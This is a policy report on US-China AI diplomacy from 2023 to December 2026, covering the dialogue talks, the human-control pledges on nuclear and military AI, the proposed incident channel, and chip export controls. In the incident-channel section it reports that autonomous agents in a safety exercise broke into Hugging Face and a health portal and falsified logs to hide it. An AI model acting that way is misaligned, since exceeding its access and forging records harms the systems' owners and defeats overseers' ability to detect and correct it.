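In Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold the first talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Anadolu Agency's *US, Chinese officials meet in Geneva to discuss risks of artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that Yang Tao, the Chinese diplomat responsible for North America and Oceania, attended with officials from the science ministry and other agencies. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side.

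The White House described the meeting beforehand as an exchange of views on the risks of advanced AI systems. China's Foreign Ministry said afterwards that the meeting had also covered global governance. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington treated them as a specialised security matter. The delegations fit this account, since a diplomat spoke for China while technology and security officials spoke for the United States.

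*Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) reported that both sides called the talks "constructive". Their summaries were less friendly, however. The White House said its officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing said its officials had objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. In August 2024, after talks between Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, China indicated there would be a second round, according to *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (Geopolitechs, 2024). That round does not appear to have taken place before Biden left office.

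Biden and Xi agreed on one narrow point when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. Renshaw and Hunnicutt, in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*, quote a White House statement that both leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, calls this the two countries' first such agreement and says it followed months in which China was reportedly reluctant to discuss nuclear arms at all.

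The promise required little of the United States, because the Biden administration had banned the use of AI to bypass its nuclear launch procedures a month earlier. Sullivan told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI control of its weapons, and called human control a straightforward place to start, according to The Edge Singapore.

The Lima statement is more precise than almost anything in the summit declarations because it specifies that humans must make one particular decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. It does not cover the steps before that decision. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president ordered a launch in response, a human would still have made the decision, so the promise would not have been broken.

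### Beijing, May 2026

The next agreement came 18 months later, after Donald Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, told a press briefing that the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs reported that the White House made no formal announcement at the time.

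Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the summit as a whole and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine about how the two powers should get along. A promise to talk about AI fits such a doctrine better than it fits a list of deals, which may explain why Beijing, rather than Washington, announced it.

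In Washington, the proposed talks raised suspicions about what China might get in return. Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed a discussion of how to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. But they warned that the talks must not become "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender", and accused Trump of encouraging the sale of advanced chips to China.

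Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that approval by the two presidents produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on what they learn.

### Washington, September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed in New York on 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, to set up a formal dialogue with an "incident line" (*US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*). Bessent also wanted protocols to help both sides agree on the leading dangers, and suggested that these included uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described this as the countries' first AI dialogue. It was the first under Trump, which is probably why both governments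 later referred to a "next exchange".

Trump lowered expectations before he met Xi on 24 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) quotes his social media post about AI: "I want to leave it exactly where it is." He claimed that China agreed and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. At the White House that day, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control.

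The governments published their results separately. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) describe the AI agreement in nearly identical sentences.

| Subject | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
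| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

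The match is too close to be an accident, so negotiators probably agreed on one text and let each government choose its own name for the technology. The two governments had also moved closer in how they described their relationship. In May the White House (2026) had based it on "fairness and reciprocity", and in September both governments based it on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity".

### Trump's new name for AI

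Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a replacement for "artificial intelligence" because he disliked the word "artificial", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) credits him with coining the term in this sense. Researchers had long used "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use the new term but did not change the legal definition of AI. An "SI incident" could therefore involve an ordinary AI system, such as an office chatbot.

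The claim that Xi accepted the term comes only from the American side. According to the White House text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the leaders agreed to use it for "the applicable emerging technologies", which the text does not identify. Even Bessent had called the talks the "U.S.-China AI Dialogue" on 21 September.

China has responded carefully. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Foreign Ministry's account of the next summit attributed the term "super intelligence" to Trump and described Xi as talking about AI. Trump told reporters the following day that Xi liked the term too. Beijing's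 own texts suggest that it was being polite to Trump and had not adopted his term.

The disagreement does little harm as long as both sides know they mean the same thing. It could cause trouble if they tried to write a rule for AI that exceeds human ability, because "superintelligence", the usual word for such AI, now has a second official meaning in Washington.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent gave more details of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reported that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

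Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during an Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

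No published text confirms the agreement on human control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it was not in any written statement released after the talks. Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), but that account does not mention armed forces. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China promised greater cooperation on AI in its readout. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account.

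The only joint text from Shenzhen was a declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin later that day. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists its four subjects as nuclear risks, fuel supplies, reform of the United Nations and the immunity of state officials from international courts. The declaration contains nothing on AI. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

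Bessent gave CNBC three versions of the military understanding. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then of AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions", and finally of no "major military operation" starting without human involvement. The broadest version would cover systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person can react. The narrowest would not cover them, and would allow AI to choose targets once a commander had ordered the attack.

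TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI so it can decide faster than its adversaries. Without clear limits, he warned, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendation. Humans would then be formally involved in decisions that the machine was effectively making.

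The understanding is therefore weaker than the one from Lima in 2024, which covered a single decision and at least appeared in an official readout. It is still a little surprising, because nine months earlier neither government had endorsed the A Coruña statement on military AI, which also affirmed human responsibility. Xi may have found the idea easier to accept in a private conversation that committed him to nothing in writing.

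Trump's remarks that week seem contradictory. At the APEC meeting he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reported. He called it "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements". A day later, at the White House, he said he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

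These statements would be consistent if Trump objects to many countries writing rules for American companies but not to a deal between himself and Xi. Michael Kratsios made a similar distinction at the United Nations. But this doesn't explain why Trump rejected new guardrails in September, even with China. By November he was under pressure from a series of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. That pressure may have changed his mind.

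It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither government appears to have announced that it did. Bessent sat beside Trump in the meeting with Xi, so the two sides may regard that conversation as the promised exchange. If so, the exchange was brief, since the presidents met for about an hour before continuing over lunch and also had trade, Taiwan, Iran and drugs to discuss.

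### How an incident channel would run

Neither government has published a design for the channel. Specialists have described what it would need, and a recent accident shows how it might be used. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models. They then tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal.

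Suppose some of these agents had gone on to enter a Chinese power company's network. OpenAI might notice that its agents had left the exercise, but false logs could delay that discovery. If the power company noticed the intrusion first, it would see an attack from American computers and might not be able to tell a failed experiment from an operation by US intelligence. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* warns of this kind of mistake.

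OpenAI would then have to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic systems requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has only part of such a system, because California's and New York's laws send those reports to state officials and give developers days to file them. By the time a report reached Washington, Chinese officials might already have decided how to retaliate.

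Federal officials would next have to judge whether the incident was serious enough to pass on. Triolo thought one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The agents in the power company's network would meet Triolo's test as soon as they got in, but Chan's only if they caused serious damage. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but produces more calls, which officials may stop treating as urgent.

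If the two governments have not agreed on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, each can misread the other's silence. China might assume that Washington would have called about any real accident and conclude that an intrusion was deliberate, when American officials may have thought it too minor to mention.

The American official would then need to know whom to call. Triolo suggested using dedicated technical staff, either in existing safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government has publicly named a contact. Bessent and He lead the talks, but they are economic policymakers and would need someone else to explain what an agent had done. The US testing centre has the expertise but few resources. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both presidents quickly, so the contacts would need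 a way to bypass their superiors.

A useful first message would contain only the time of the incident, the addresses the agents were using, what the developer had done to stop them, and a statement that nobody had ordered the attack. The Chinese contact would acknowledge it, ask the power company to block those addresses, and advise leaders to wait before responding. Later messages could explain the cause.

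Secrecy could stop the process at almost every stage. A company may not want to admit that it lost control of its agents. A government may fear that describing a failure will show its rival how to cause another, or reveal how the government detected an intrusion. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting messages to technical facts and making them voluntary, so that neither government gains an advantage or takes on an enforceable duty.

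Logogram would also keep deliberate attacks by either state out of the channel and send complaints about them elsewhere. That separation is sensible but hard to maintain, because a government that had deliberately attacked its rival could use the channel to call the attack an accident. The recipient would need evidence that it could check against its own records.

### What earlier hotlines suggest

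The best-known model is the direct link between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to it in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The link carried typed text rather than speech, which gave each side time to translate and think. Operators sent test messages every hour, so both governments knew the line worked and someone was reading the messages.

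The hotline between Washington and Moscow helped most when one side needed to explain something that looked threatening. During the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Soviet leaders that the American aircraft flying towards the ship were going to help it, not to join the war. A message about runaway AI agents would have the same purpose. Soviet forces could check Johnson's explanation by watching the aircraft, but China could not see inside OpenAI's systems to check an explanation about AI agents.

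Communication between the American and Chinese armed forces has been less dependable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Beijing tends to make contact conditional on a rival's good behaviour, whereas Washington wants it most when relations are bad. This difference could also leave a warning about AI unanswered.

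Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, are more hopeful. They cite the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, which began under a 1998 agreement, as evidence that such dialogues can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical. But China cancelled those talks in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

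Logogram proposes using the channel regularly, even when there is no emergency, much as the operators in Washington and Moscow did. Officials who already know each other are more likely to answer a call. Routine use can't force a government to answer, but it would show early if one side had stopped answering.

In September the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to China's Foreign Ministry. If an AI system on a warship or drone malfunctioned, officials would have to know whether to use the military line or the AI line.

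### Chips and the limits of cooperation

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on China's access to AI chips. The United States had limited exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. But those controls mainly covered the hardware, so a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre abroad.

The new rule targets this remote access. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, and requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster says the rule is aimed at data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi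 models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

China's commerce ministry said it was "strongly dissatisfied" and threatened countermeasures. China had a means of retaliating because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, The Straits Times reported. Manufacturers need these minerals to make chips and other electronics.

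Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. China's readout of the meeting did not mention chips. Xi spoke only of managing differences constructively, and Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that Trump was Xi's "best option" for stopping further controls. China had behaved similarly in 2023, when it attended the Bletchley summit two weeks after Washington tightened its chip rules. On this evidence, chip controls anger Beijing but do not make it leave talks on AI.

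Trump has not been consistent about how far the controls should go. He reportedly put off tougher limits before the trip, saying, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that China could buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they would no longer be the most advanced. Bessent said the older H200 is the best chip that Chinese companies can currently buy under licence, and they have ordered few of them. So far, this gives little support to the Senate Democrats' fear that Washington would trade chips for talks.

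Bessent sees no conflict between the two policies. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". His department helped draft the new controls while he was leading the dialogue.

However, the policies affect each other. Matt Clifford found in Beijing that China was more willing to discuss AI safety in 2023, when it felt far behind. Controls that keep it behind might therefore encourage it to talk. But they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that any American proposal for limits is another attempt to hold their country back, and to share as little as possible about their models.

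### Near the limit, a first step or mostly symbolic?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House security official, thinks the September agreements may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Neither government therefore wants to accept a limit that might decide the race. The record supports him, since in more than two years of contact the two sides have agreed to talk, to warn each other and to keep humans in charge of certain decisions, but not to restrict any model. In 2024 China-US Focus also considered a formal AI treaty unlikely and suggested an incident hotline.

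McGuire nonetheless thinks talks could build confidence by helping both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each side sees those risks and what it can do about them at home. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, would begin the talks with misuse by non-state actors, including how to reduce AI-enabled cyber incidents. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the September summit, which produced no breakthrough, for setting up working groups that might keep disputes from escalating.

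The argument that the results are symbolic is strongest for Shenzhen, where the military understanding has no text and the "joint guardrails" have no content. Like the 2015 promise on commercial hacking, the understanding also depends on facts that outsiders can rarely establish, and nobody has proposed a way to verify it. The incident channel, by contrast, could work without inspections or trust in the other side's wider intentions. Aalok Mehta of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the channel's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much priority each government gave it.

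The two governments could easily name the contacts, announce a successful test or report that one side had warned the other about a real accident, all without revealing technical details. As of 6 December 2026, they had done none of these publicly. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the Miami summit later that month.
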